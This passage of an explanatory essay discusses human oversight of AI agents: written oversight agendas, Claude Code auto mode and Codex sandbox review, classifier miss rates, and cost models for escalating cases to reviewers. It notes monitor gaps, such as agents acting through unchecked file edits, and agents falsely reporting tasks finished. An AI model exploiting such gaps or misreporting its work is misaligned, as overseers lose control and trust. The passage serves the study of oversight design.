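- *Escalation triggers* are the conditions for handing a case back to her. They can refer to the agent's uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes, or a drift over many actions, such as the third student refused in a week.

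The refund manager's €100 cap is both a boundary and a trigger. The agent can't infer from the cap alone why the shop pays refunds, which would matter if it received a €60 claim of a kind the returns policy doesn't cover.

Baum and colleagues want the agenda to contain reasons as well as rules, because a new fact can defeat a reason. For example, the group leader's agent may have a rule to turn down unsolicited media requests, and then receive one from an old collaborator who is writing as a journalist. She could have written an exception for him only if she had foreseen his request. If she had recorded why she turns such requests down, perhaps because most come from strangers whom the press office can help, the agent would have some chance of recognizing that the reason doesn't apply to him.

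An agenda also needs something to enforce it. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build limits into the agent's decision process, or restrict the agent from outside, for instance by cutting off its network access. Baum and colleagues expect a deployment to need all three. If no available mechanism can make the agent respond to an agenda, they regard the agenda as a statement of intent rather than oversight.

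### Specification, operation and inspection

The group leader won't get the agenda right the first time, so Baum and colleagues describe a cycle for revising it, which they call a spiral because each round should improve the agenda. In the specification phase, she writes the agenda, perhaps trying a draft on simulated messages first. The agent then operates under it. In the inspection phase, she reads what the agent did, with help from software and from the people it affected, and revises the agenda.

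People do most of their learning during inspection. The group leader reads through a week of refusals and discovers a commitment to her students that she had never written down. She also finds cases the agenda didn't cover, where the agent had to choose. Her reaction to its choices shows her what she wants, or that she isn't sure. Other people may object for reasons she hadn't considered. For example, a student might point out that a refusal with no alternative date reads as a dismissal.

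These reviews can happen at different intervals. The agent might flag an action during a session, and she might check its work each evening, look for patterns once a month, and rewrite the agenda more thoroughly when she takes on a new role. All of these reviews require a record that she can compare with the agenda and that shows patterns across many actions. Baum and colleagues say that a million machine-readable justifications would not meet this need, even if each one were correct. Her revisions must also reach the agent before the next inspection.

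The cycle would not have helped the students the agent turned away in the first week, because the group leader would have found the pattern only afterwards, as she might have with an ordinary monthly review. But anticipatory oversight gives her a standard for judging the pattern a failure and a place to make the correction.

In another version of the example, the harm is harder to repair. The agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a correspondent who asked for it and had a use for it, then does the same for others until half a dozen people have confidential work. She can't take a manuscript back, though she could still offer a student a meeting on Monday. If an action can't be undone, she needs a boundary or a required approval from the first day, because what she learns on Friday comes too late.

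### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode, whose classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, shows what people write when they govern an agent's design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The first covers actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and any others the user has chosen to always allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which programmers can review later and usually undo because version control records each change. The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier judges each action in this tier before it runs.

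The tiers therefore determine when review happens. Reads are not reviewed, edits can be reviewed afterwards, and all other actions are reviewed beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, edits to a few files inside the project, including Claude Code's own settings, are exceptions and also go to the classifier.

Anthropic wrote the classifier's basic instructions, which are the same for everyone. They cover how to work out what a command really does and how to tell whether the user authorised it. People complete the instructions in three places.

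The first is a description of the trusted environment. By default, the classifier trusts only the project's directory and the online repositories linked to it. A company can add its own code repositories, storage and internal websites by describing them in ordinary prose, which Anthropic suggests writing as if for a new engineer. The description determines what counts as "outside". Copying a file to a storage account is routine if the company owns the account and a leak if it doesn't, though the command may look the same. A company can also name the databases and live systems that need the most protection.

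The second is the list of blocked categories, which come in two strengths. A hard block applies whatever the user asks for, while a written exception or a specific request can lift a soft block. The built-in soft blocks include deploying to live systems and "force-pushing", which overwrites the shared history of a project. Anthropic explains that a request to clean up a repository doesn't authorise a force-push, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. The people who set a block's strength therefore decide whether a user can lift it by asking for the specific action.

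The third is the list of exceptions, which allows harmless actions that would otherwise be blocked. By default, it includes installing software packages that the project already lists.

People can also require human approval for particular commands, such as those that publish code, and leave auto mode on for everything else. They can set limits while they work, too. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until she lifts the limit. Anthropic says Claude cannot lift it by deciding for itself that she has finished her review.

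Auto mode's fallback to manual approval, after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, is an escalation trigger. Anthropic set both limits, and users cannot change them. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. If no user was present, Anthropic's original design ended the run when it reached a limit. In the current version, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working, so reaching a limit no longer brings in a person.

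According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. The user can then authorise the action once, write an exception for that kind of command, or add the destination to the trusted environment. Adding the destination affects everything the agent sends there from then on, so it deserves more thought than a single approval prompt.

Auto mode covers two of the four parts of an agenda, boundaries and triggers, in detail. Purposes come mostly from the user's request and a file of project instructions. Considerations get less coverage because the built-in rules are mainly about damage, secrets and security. The classifier can see earlier commands in the session, but it rules only on the pending one and keeps a running count only of blocked actions. If the secretary agent worked under auto mode, the classifier would allow each refusal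 of a student and the count would stay at zero. The closest auto mode comes to checking a pattern of actions is when Claude hands part of a task to a helper agent. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did and attaches a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

### Codex and its sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and its access to the network. It doesn't need approval for what it does there. To act outside the sandbox, it has to ask. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting in which a second AI agent answers these requests in place of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

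*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewing agent never saw the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, which Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Whoever set the sandbox's boundaries had in effect approved all of those actions in advance, and this was by far the largest decision anyone made about the 10,000 actions.

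If too many routine requests reach the reviewing agent, OpenAI advises users to adjust the boundary, for example by adding one scratch folder, before teaching the reviewer to approve more. Users and companies can also edit the reviewer's written policy, preferably starting from a copy of the full default text.

OpenAI (2026) has also published some of the settings it uses for its own staff. Codex may contact a list of approved websites, cannot contact a public text-sharing site, and needs approval to contact unfamiliar sites. Commands that only inspect live systems run without approval. The company logs users' requests, approval decisions, the results of the agent's actions and any blocked connections. Its security team uses these logs to investigate alerts, and other staff use them to see how often the sandbox gets in the way and which settings need tuning. This is the inspection phase of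 the cycle, except that an AI system reads the logs first and passes its analysis to the security team.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, most edits inside the project, actions allowed in advance | Whatever the sandbox and command rules allow |
| Goes to an AI reviewer | Everything else, unless a rule blocks it or requires a person | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
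| People write | Trusted environment, blocked categories, exceptions | Sandbox limits, command rules, the reviewer's policy |
| Stops after | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, while working on one request |
| User's override | Can mark a blocked action for another try | Can approve one more try, which the reviewer may still refuse |

The two stopping rules treat occasional refusals differently. In a long enough Claude Code session, they will add up to twenty and bring the user back. In Codex, they stop the agent only if they reach ten of the last fifty reviews. The systems also differ in how much weight they give the user's approval. A Codex user who approves a refused action gives the reviewing agent a reason to allow it, but the action stays blocked if the written policy rules out overrides for that kind of action.

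Claude Code users can add a sandbox too, but auto mode doesn't depend on one. When the feature launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. The company's current guide doesn't list isolation as a requirement and describes a sandbox as an extra layer of defence. A team that follows the current guide relies more on the classifier and on its own written rules.

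### Can anyone specify enough in advance?

An obvious objection is that nobody can foresee enough cases. The group leader would have to anticipate the students, the manuscripts, the collaborator who writes for newspapers, and hundreds of other cases that will never occur to her. If the agent acts well only in the cases she planned for, she has replaced many small decisions with a single design decision that she cannot get right.

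Baum and colleagues accept that no finite set of rules could cover every case, because they think the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. They therefore require only that the agenda be *articulated*. The person governing the design writes down what she can, marks what she hasn't decided, and relies on inspection to find the rest.

Anthropic began auto mode with more than twenty block rules, drawing on a log of its agents' past mistakes, and at least seven later releases added new categories. One addition stops the agent from disabling tests that guard a program's security, and another stops it from posting links whose addresses contain private content. Anthropic has also loosened rules. It used to block every direct push to a project's main branch, then allowed routine ones, and now allows pushes there by default while still checking what they contain.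 Even with full-time engineers and a large supply of real cases, Anthropic could not write the list in one go, but it could keep improving it. It advises customers to work the same way, starting from the defaults and adding entries as blocks come up.

The reply is weaker in two places, because revision requires that someone notice the failure and that the people affected can recover from it. They can recover from a week of missed meetings but not from a leaked manuscript. Baum and colleagues would presumably answer that irreversible actions belong behind a boundary or a trigger. That is sensible, but the overseer must then foresee at least which kinds of action are irreversible.

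The other weakness is that an incomplete agenda leaves more for the agent to interpret. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, in which language models handled tidy ethical cases well but struggled to identify what mattered morally when a case included irrelevant detail. Models have improved a great deal since, so the finding may be out of date. But Anthropic had a similar problem with its classifier. In most of the dangerous actions that it wrongly allowed, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, so a longer list of dangers would not have helped. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but had found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

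So the objection is decisive against any plan to write the rules once and never revise them, but it is much weaker against a plan that includes regular revision, provided the early mistakes are small.

### The illusion of control

A second objection is that written rules may make people feel in control when they aren't. A company can satisfy an auditor with an agenda, a schedule of inspections and a file of revisions while the agent goes on as before. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and offer three replies. An agenda that contains reasons is easier than a bare list to distinguish from a box-ticking document. An inspection that looks for patterns over many actions is easier to distinguish from mere record-keeping. And the person in charge still has to answer for the outcome, whether or not she completed the paperwork. Baum and colleagues concede that none of this prevents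 the illusion of control, and claim only that it makes the illusion possible to identify.

The replies are sound as far as they go, but someone still has to examine the design, and the record of ordinary users is not encouraging. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule to let shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which in practice permits nearly anything. It is unclear whether those are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules, but even in the second case, almost half of the rule-writers let nearly everything through. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI did the same. By writing such rules these people set a policy, though many presumably only wanted to stop the interruptions.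 Auto mode suspends rules this broad while it is on.

Careful users can be mistaken about their own rules too. Suppose someone adds a soft block to her auto mode settings but leaves out the short marker that keeps the defaults. Her rule then replaces the entire built-in list, including the blocks on force-pushing and on deploying to live systems. She believes she has tightened the settings, but she has removed most of them. Anthropic provides a command that prints the rules in force, which would show her the mistake if she thought to run it. A limit she states in conversation can also disappear, because the software condenses long conversations and may drop the message that contained it. Anthropic therefore recommends a permanent rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

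A person can also adopt a detailed agenda without thinking about it. Claude Code can draft the description of the trusted environment by scanning a project and the commands from recent sessions. The user then accepts or discards the whole draft, and can edit single entries afterwards. This saves work and may well produce a fuller description than she would have written. But if she accepts the draft as casually as many users approve commands, she grants standing permissions she never chose, and that one approval can cover thousands of later actions.

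A revision that someone can trace to a case is a better sign of control than a long agenda. If the group leader can say that she added the rule about students after reading the refusals from the second week of March, she is probably governing her agent. A year without changes to the rules means either that the agent's work has been unusually uneventful or that nobody has been reading the record.

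That reading takes time, and Baum and colleagues treat having that time as a precondition of the whole approach. They expect a deployment to fail, even with sound technology, if it leaves one person to do all the inspecting and revising without support. They also think current agents don't yet meet their technical conditions in any demanding sense, and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk deployments until agents do. Part of their evidence is a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, who deliberately provoked failures in working agents. Some of those agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. Inspection therefore needs records that don't depend on the agent's account, such as the logs of actions and connections that OpenAI keeps. If the group leader reads only her agent's summary on Friday, she may believe every student has received a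 reply when some are still waiting.

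## How many cases should be sent to a person?

The manager of the refund shop has to set a cap in his rule, which determines how many claims the clerk sees. The right cap depends on how likely harm is, how much it would cost, how much a review costs and how often the clerk catches the problem. The arithmetic is short, but estimating the inputs is harder, partly because the clerk's reliability can change with the number of cases she gets.

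### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that the reviewer catches the harm if it is there. Without a review, the shop expects to lose p × L on the case. A review saves a fraction r of that and costs c, so the manager should escalate when p × r × L is greater than c. Put as a threshold for p, the rule is to escalate when

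p > c / (rL)

Suppose checking a claim for a €500 coat costs €1, or two minutes of a clerk's time. If the clerk catches nine frauds in ten, the claim is worth checking when the chance that it is fraudulent is above 1/(0.9 × 500), which is 0.22%, or one in 450. If she catches only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, the threshold rises to 1.47%, or one in 68. By this arithmetic, a manager who learns that his clerk misses most frauds should send her fewer claims or help her catch more.

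The manager's €100 cap applies the same rule to amounts. If he thinks 1% of claims are fraudulent whatever their size, and the clerk catches 90% of those, a €1 review pays for itself on claims above about €111, so his cap is close to right. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, the cap should be about €735. A flat cap ignores that some claims are more likely to be fraudulent than others, which is why he also escalates a customer's third request in a month. With a clerk who catches 90% of fraud, reviewing a €60 request that has a 10% chance of being fraudulent saves €5.40 on average, even though the amount is below the cap. A €5 refund would need a 22% chance of fraud to justify a review.

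The clerk can also make the opposite mistake and refuse an honest customer. If she does this with probability f, and each wrongful refusal costs the shop G in lost business, the threshold becomes

p > (c + fG) / (rL + fG)

The people who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment wrongly blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. If f is 5% and G is €20, the threshold for the coat doubles from 0.22% to 0.44%.

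Some claims are so suspicious that the shop would do better to refuse them without asking a clerk. With the same numbers and the good clerk, this happens above a 26% chance of fraud, so the claims worth her time are those with a chance between 0.44% and 26%. For the clerk who catches 13.6%, the range shrinks to between 2.9% and 4.0%. Her opinion is so rarely worth the euro it costs that the shop should decide almost every claim automatically, paying those below the range and refusing those above it. This assumes that an automatic refusal costs the same €20 as a clerk's, which may not be true for customers who wanted to talk to a person.

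The manager knows L for a coat, but for a leaked manuscript or a deleted database, somebody has to make a value judgement about how bad the harm would be. He can measure r by planting known errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running such tests under the reviewers' normal workload. A test under a lighter workload would probably make the reviewers look better than they are.

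### A day of 10,000 agent actions

Most of a coding agent's actions are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions in a day, and all of them go to a classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode. If one in 1,000 is harmful, there are 10 harmful actions and 9,990 harmless ones.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. Over the day it would stop about 8.3 harmful actions, miss 1.7, and stop 40 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

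A person who read all 10,000 actions at thirty seconds each would need 83 hours, or more than ten working days. If she caught 90% of the harmful actions throughout, she would stop 9 of them, which is 0.7 more than the classifier. At €60 an hour for a programmer's time, each extra harmful action stopped would cost about €7,000. A company might pay this to protect its customer database, but nobody reads 10,000 commands with that much care. If she caught 13.6%, as the testers did, she would stop 1.4 harmful actions in the same 83 hours.

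A company could also combine the two by having a person take over the second of the classifier's two stages. The first stage is a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and the second is a slower check that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. On its own, the filter misses only 6.6% of harmful actions but blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. The person would have about 860 actions to read.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped, of 10 | Actions a person reads | Reading time |
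|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifier stages, no person | 8.3 | 0 | none |
| Person reads everything and catches 90% | 9.0 | 10,000 | 83 hours |
| Person reads everything and catches 13.6% | 1.4 | 10,000 | 83 hours |
| Fast filter, then a person who catches 90% | 8.4 | 860 | 7 hours |
| Fast filter, then a person who catches 13.6% | 1.3 | 860 | 7 hours |

On these figures, seven hours of excellent human review achieve about as much as the slower check does by itself. A poor reviewer makes things worse, because she releases most of the harmful actions that the filter had caught.

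The slower check removes about 809 false alarms a day and lets through roughly one more harmful action. That is worthwhile if a harmful action does less harm than about 780 false alarms. A single false alarm in auto mode does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way, but twenty blocks in a session bring back manual approval. False alarms would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions with the fast filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Even a company with a lot to lose from a harmful action may therefore still want the slower check.

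These results depend heavily on the inputs. The one-in-1,000 rate is an assumption. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the classifier would still stop 40 harmless ones, and about 98% of its blocks would be mistakes. The two error rates also come from different datasets. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 harmful actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The second set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. It is also small. The 17% miss rate represents only nine misses, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which would mean roughly one to three misses a day instead of 1.7.

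Newer miss rates are lower. The tester study's 11% would mean 1.1 misses in the day. Apollo Research's final figure was 7%, but Anthropic warns against reading that as the rate on real traffic. Without a new false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether the classifier got better or just stricter. Harder cases can produce much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with ambiguous permissions in which the miss rate was high, partly because agents made changes through file edits that auto mode doesn't check.

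### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades, most recently under the name *learning to defer*. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this research to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. Such a classifier sends a case to a person whenever its confidence falls below some level.

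In 2018, Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how well the person will do. If a model has 60% confidence in its answer and the available reviewer is right half the time on cases of that kind, the case should stay with the model. They proposed training the classifier and the deferral rule together, counting the person's errors as well as the machine's. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed that their training objective would not reliably lead to the best rule, even with unlimited data, and proposed one that would. With this approach, the system learns the reviewer's reliability, r in the refund formula, case by case.

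Most of this research still assumed that people had unlimited time. As Alves and colleagues point out, if one expert is better than the model and all her colleagues at everything, the ideal rule sends her every case. They also wanted to count unequal costs, since accepting a fraudulent bank customer usually costs more than turning away an honest one. Their system, DeCCaF, does this in three steps:

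1. A model estimates how likely each application is to be fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly. It learns this from past decisions, and needs only one analyst's verdict on each past case.
3. A solver shares out a batch of cases so as to get as many right as possible without exceeding any analyst's limit for that period. The costs of the two kinds of error enter earlier, as weights in the training of both models.

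Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones. Fraud made up 1.1% of the synthetic applications, and DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The nine analysts were synthetic too, so the result depends on how realistically the researchers simulated human mistakes. The experiment gave each analyst and the classifier roughly a tenth of the cases, so the saving came from sending the right cases to the right analyst, with hardly any change in how many each one read. A shop with two clerks could do a simple version of this by sending photographs to the clerk who is better at spotting doctored ones.

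### When there are more cases than hours

Suppose 600 claims a day pass the refund shop's threshold and the clerk can read only 240, so each claim she reads keeps her from reading another. The manager can account for this by adding a price for her time, w, to the cost of each review, which makes the threshold (c + w)/(rL). He raises w until only about 240 claims a day pass. If w reaches €4, the threshold for the €500 coat rises from 0.22% to 1.1%. The €4 is what the shop loses on the best claim she leaves unread, after subtracting the cost of reading it. If w stays that high for weeks, he should hire a second clerk.

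Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) give a formula of the same kind in *Queue & AI*, as part of a model of AI-assisted work. A reviewer glances at an AI's draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and should check it properly when that likelihood exceeds θ/(κK). Here θ is the value of her time, κ measures how quickly checking reduces the remaining risk, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. The difference is that θ depends on the queue. When the team is busy, an hour spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so θ goes up and she checks less.

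In Bartolucci and Vivo's worked example, the same number of drafts arrive, but more of them are risky. Risky drafts take longer to check, and missed errors come back as extra work. The queue grows and the threshold for checking a draft rises from 0.106 to 0.329, so a draft with a 30% chance of error is no longer checked. The reviewer also spends almost three-quarters less time on a draft with a 50% chance of error. The team checks less when there are more errors to find, even though the reviewer is neither tired nor careless and each of her choices makes sense given the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the example's parameters, so only the direction of the change should carry over to a real office.

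They also use an example to show why average speed is a poor guide to whether a team can cope. A task takes one hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of the time an error slips through and causes much longer repairs, which brings the average to 51 minutes. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes when people do the work by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. So the refund manager should include in L the hours his clerk will spend sorting out a bad payment, since the same clerk has to review the next claim.

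Queues also grow and shrink during the day, which is a problem for any fixed threshold. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes how social media companies typically remove a post if its estimated harm is above one threshold, leave it up if the estimate is below a lower threshold, and send it to a person if it falls between the two. In the spring of 2023, Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. With fixed thresholds, too many posts are sent to reviewers at busy times, and harmful ones do damage while they wait, while at quiet times reviewers could have checked some of the posts that were decided automatically.

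In Lykouris and Weng's method, the system sends a post to a person if the review would avoid more loss than it would cause by delaying other posts. The system estimates the loss from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this method did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue, but they assume that a reviewer always recognises a harmful post.

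They also argue that cases near the line aren't always the best use of a person's time. Suppose the shop regularly gets claims for slightly scuffed shoes, all a little doubtful and none worth much. It also gets claims for phones, most of them honest and a few of them €900 frauds. The shoe claims may be closer to the line on average, but the clerk's time is better spent on the phone claims because she can find something there that the model can't predict.

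A company could apply all this with a simple quota. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and period, and tracking how long requests have been waiting. With a quota of 240 claims, the refund manager would still have to decide what happens to the 241st. Holding it until morning could make an honest customer wait, but paying it right away would mean skipping the check just because the quota was full.

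### When the reviewer gets tired

If we only put a price on the clerk's time, we assume that her 200th review is as good as her 20th. But Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and doctors have a similar problem. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which a radiologist made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, compared with 50 on a typical day.

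Their system, FALCON, counts the cases the person has handled and takes this into account when deciding whether to send her another. In the simulation, her accuracy rises a little as she warms up and then falls. On a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object, for example, the simulated person starts at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaks at 80% to 100%, and ends at 40% to 50%. The classifier alone gets 65%. A hard image should therefore go to her early in the session but stay with the classifier late in the session, when it is more accurate than she is.

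FALCON is also trained to control how many cases it sends to the person. One penalty increases whenever the system sends too many, much as the refund manager raises w until the queue fits the day, and another applies if it sends too few. FALCON was more accurate than the methods that ignored fatigue on all four image collections, whatever share of the cases people handled. But Zhang and colleagues simulated the people and chose the shape of the fatigue curves, drawing on psychological research. They also assumed that people recover fully overnight and not at all during the day, so their model can't show how much a break during the day would help.

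Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to coding agents. In this simulation a reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is her capacity. Up to C reviews, she catches every dangerous action. Each review after that costs her two percentage points, until she catches only one in five. With a capacity of 25, her reliability at the 45th review is 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 0.6, and she reaches the minimum at the 65th.

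Turan gave each of 125 actions a risk score, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that scored below a threshold went ahead, and the others went to the simulated reviewer. Dangerous actions could get through because their score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired. Lowering the threshold reduced the failures from low scores but increased those from fatigue, because the reviewer had more cases to check. Sending only some of the actions to the reviewer gave the best result.

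| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer has a capacity of 25, asking her about 80 actions is safer than asking her about all 125. With all 125, she would be at her minimum for roughly the last 60. Raising her capacity from 10 to 25 greatly changes how much danger gets through but does not change the best escalation rate.

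Suppose the clerk in the refund shop is past her capacity and has 20 claims still to read, each with a 1% chance of a €500 fraud. On Turan's curve, one extra review now lowers her reliability on each of those claims by two percentage points. This costs the shop an expected 20 × 0.02 × 0.01 × €500, or €2, on top of the €1 for the review itself. The manager should therefore enter €3 in the formula as the cost of the review, which triples the threshold for the coat.

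The case for escalating less is strong only if people tire roughly as Turan assumes. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve and calls for a study that measures the curve in real reviewers. The curve also starts with a perfect reviewer, but Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even early in a session.

The 64% figure isn't a sound basis for anyone's settings either. Turan chose the 125 actions to be difficult, and 83 of them counted as dangerous, compared with only 10 in the day of 10,000 actions. Escalating 64% of that day's actions would mean 6,400 prompts and 53 hours of reading. Turan was also the only person to label the actions. The three "reviewers" who labelled them again were personas played by a language model. Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious persona labelled 45 actions safe,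 while the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. This gap may reflect real differences in how much risk people tolerate, or only how a model plays a cautious person.

The case for escalating fewer actions came entirely from the reviewer's limits. Without fatigue, the best policy for the same set was to escalate almost everything. Turan treated letting through the worst kind of action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which made a review worthwhile if there was more than about a 2% chance that the action was of that kind. In this set, a quarter of the actions were of the worst kind.

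Turan restricts the argument to subjective judgements whose results come late. Where the truth eventually comes out, as with bank fraud, a company can check both the person and the machine against it and use whichever does better. Refund fraud is mostly like bank fraud in this respect, so the shop could find out within a few months whether its clerk beats its agent on €300 claims, provided it also follows up some of the claims it never escalated.

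### What a review costs

The remaining input is c. The most widely quoted figure comes from banking, where human oversight supposedly makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a customer-service agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, credits the figure to the consulting firm McKinsey and uses it to argue that too much human approval can cancel the savings from automation.

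The figure appears in McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), which puts the cost of running the AI model at 20% to 25%. McKinsey says both figures come from its own experience but gives no sample or method, so readers can't check how many banks they cover or what counts as oversight. The figures also exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and the people who maintain the agent. McKinsey adds that model costs are much more significant for work such as writing code. The figure is a plausible estimate for one kind of job, but not for the cost of human oversight in general.

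McKinsey doesn't publish a cost per review, but its examples allow a rough estimate. Signing up 2,500 new bank customers a year with a conversational agent costs $10,000 to $15,000, and signing up 5,000 costs $15,000 to $20,000, so the extra customers cost about $2 each. McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10% to 20% of these runs. If oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the $2, as it does in customer service, each review costs roughly $7 to $15. The share may differ for this task, so the estimate could be well off, but it suggests that a specialist's review costs far more than the €1 in the refund example. At €10 a review, the threshold for a €500 loss rises from 0.22% to 2.2%, even if the reviewer catches 90% of errors.

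Oversight can be worth its cost even when it takes a large share of the budget. If the reviews cost $1.50 per customer and prevent $5 of fraud per customer, the bank should keep them even if they make up 75% of the running cost. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer exceptions arise and each takes less time to review. This is better than just reviewing less, because a clearer screen can both lower c and raise r, which could make it worthwhile for the refund manager to send his clerk more cases.

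The Business Times piece says banks should explain which risk each human checkpoint reduces and look for evidence of which checkpoints catch real problems and which only add delay. It says a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer hardly ever intervenes. The formula doesn't include that benefit, so a bank that keeps a checkpoint for this reason can't justify it by the number of errors caught and has to judge its value separately.

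## Who should set the thresholds?

The refund manager's formula works with whatever losses he enters, but it doesn't determine whose losses he should enter. Suppose the clerk is away and the agent must either pay or refuse a €500 claim. Paying a fraudster costs the shop €500, and refusing an honest customer costs it €20 in lost business. If p is the chance of fraud, the agent should refuse when 500p is more than 20(1 − p), which happens when p is above 3.8%. It would therefore refuse a customer who is 95% likely to be honest.

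That customer also loses the €500 the shop owed her. If the manager counts her loss in full, a wrongful refusal costs €520, and the agent should refuse only when the chance of fraud is above 51%. If he counts it at half, the threshold is 35%. The estimate of fraud is the same in all three cases. The thresholds differ because he gives different weight to a loss that somebody else bears, and he cannot determine that weight from data on fraud, however much he has.

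Coding agents raise the same question. The slower second check in Claude Code's auto mode removes most false alarms but lets more harm through. According to gu-log (2026), a summary of Anthropic's engineering post, auto mode with this check misses 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, up from 1.8%. The programmer gets fewer interruptions, but if the data is a customer database, the customers bear much of the harm from a leak. Anthropic may have struck the right balance, but no one can tell from the error rates without first deciding how many interruptions are acceptable to prevent one leak.

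### What each party knows and gains

The provider sees the most cases. Anthropic can measure its classifier on thousands of real actions and pay outsiders to attack it, which few customers could do. But it knows much less about what any one action means to the customer. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic researchers examined almost a million actions that agents took through the company's public API, but they couldn't tell whether the financial trades among them were real or simulated.

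A looser setting makes the provider's product more attractive. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies that adopted it submit about 25% more batches of code for merging, though keen programmers may be more likely to switch it on. Longer unattended runs presumably mean more paid use. But a well-publicised accident would hurt sales, and the company gave up some income when it stopped charging subscribers on several plans for the classifier's work. The company has reason to choose a setting that customers find convenient and that doesn't embarrass it, which may or may not be the safest one.

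The organisation deploying the system knows which database is live, what a leak would cost and what it has promised its customers. A looser setting saves it staff time, but it also pays for much of the damage to its own systems, so it has a reason to restrain its employees. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. But a company will tend to undercount losses that fall on outsiders, as the refund manager does when he enters €20 for an honest customer who has lost €500.

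A regulator can bind all firms and, if they have to report accidents, compare them. It knows the least about any particular system and takes the longest to revise its decisions. Officials probably attract more blame for a disaster they permitted than for thousands of late refunds, which gives them a reason to set tight thresholds. Regular contact with large providers may push them towards looser ones.

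The people affected by a system's decisions know what an error does to them, but they don't all want the same threshold. A customer with a broken kettle wants the shop to pay quickly. A customer who never returns anything helps pay for fraud through higher prices, and may prefer stricter checks. Customers usually exert control by complaining or shopping elsewhere, but someone whose records leak through a company's coding agent may never have heard of the company.

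### When users hold the control

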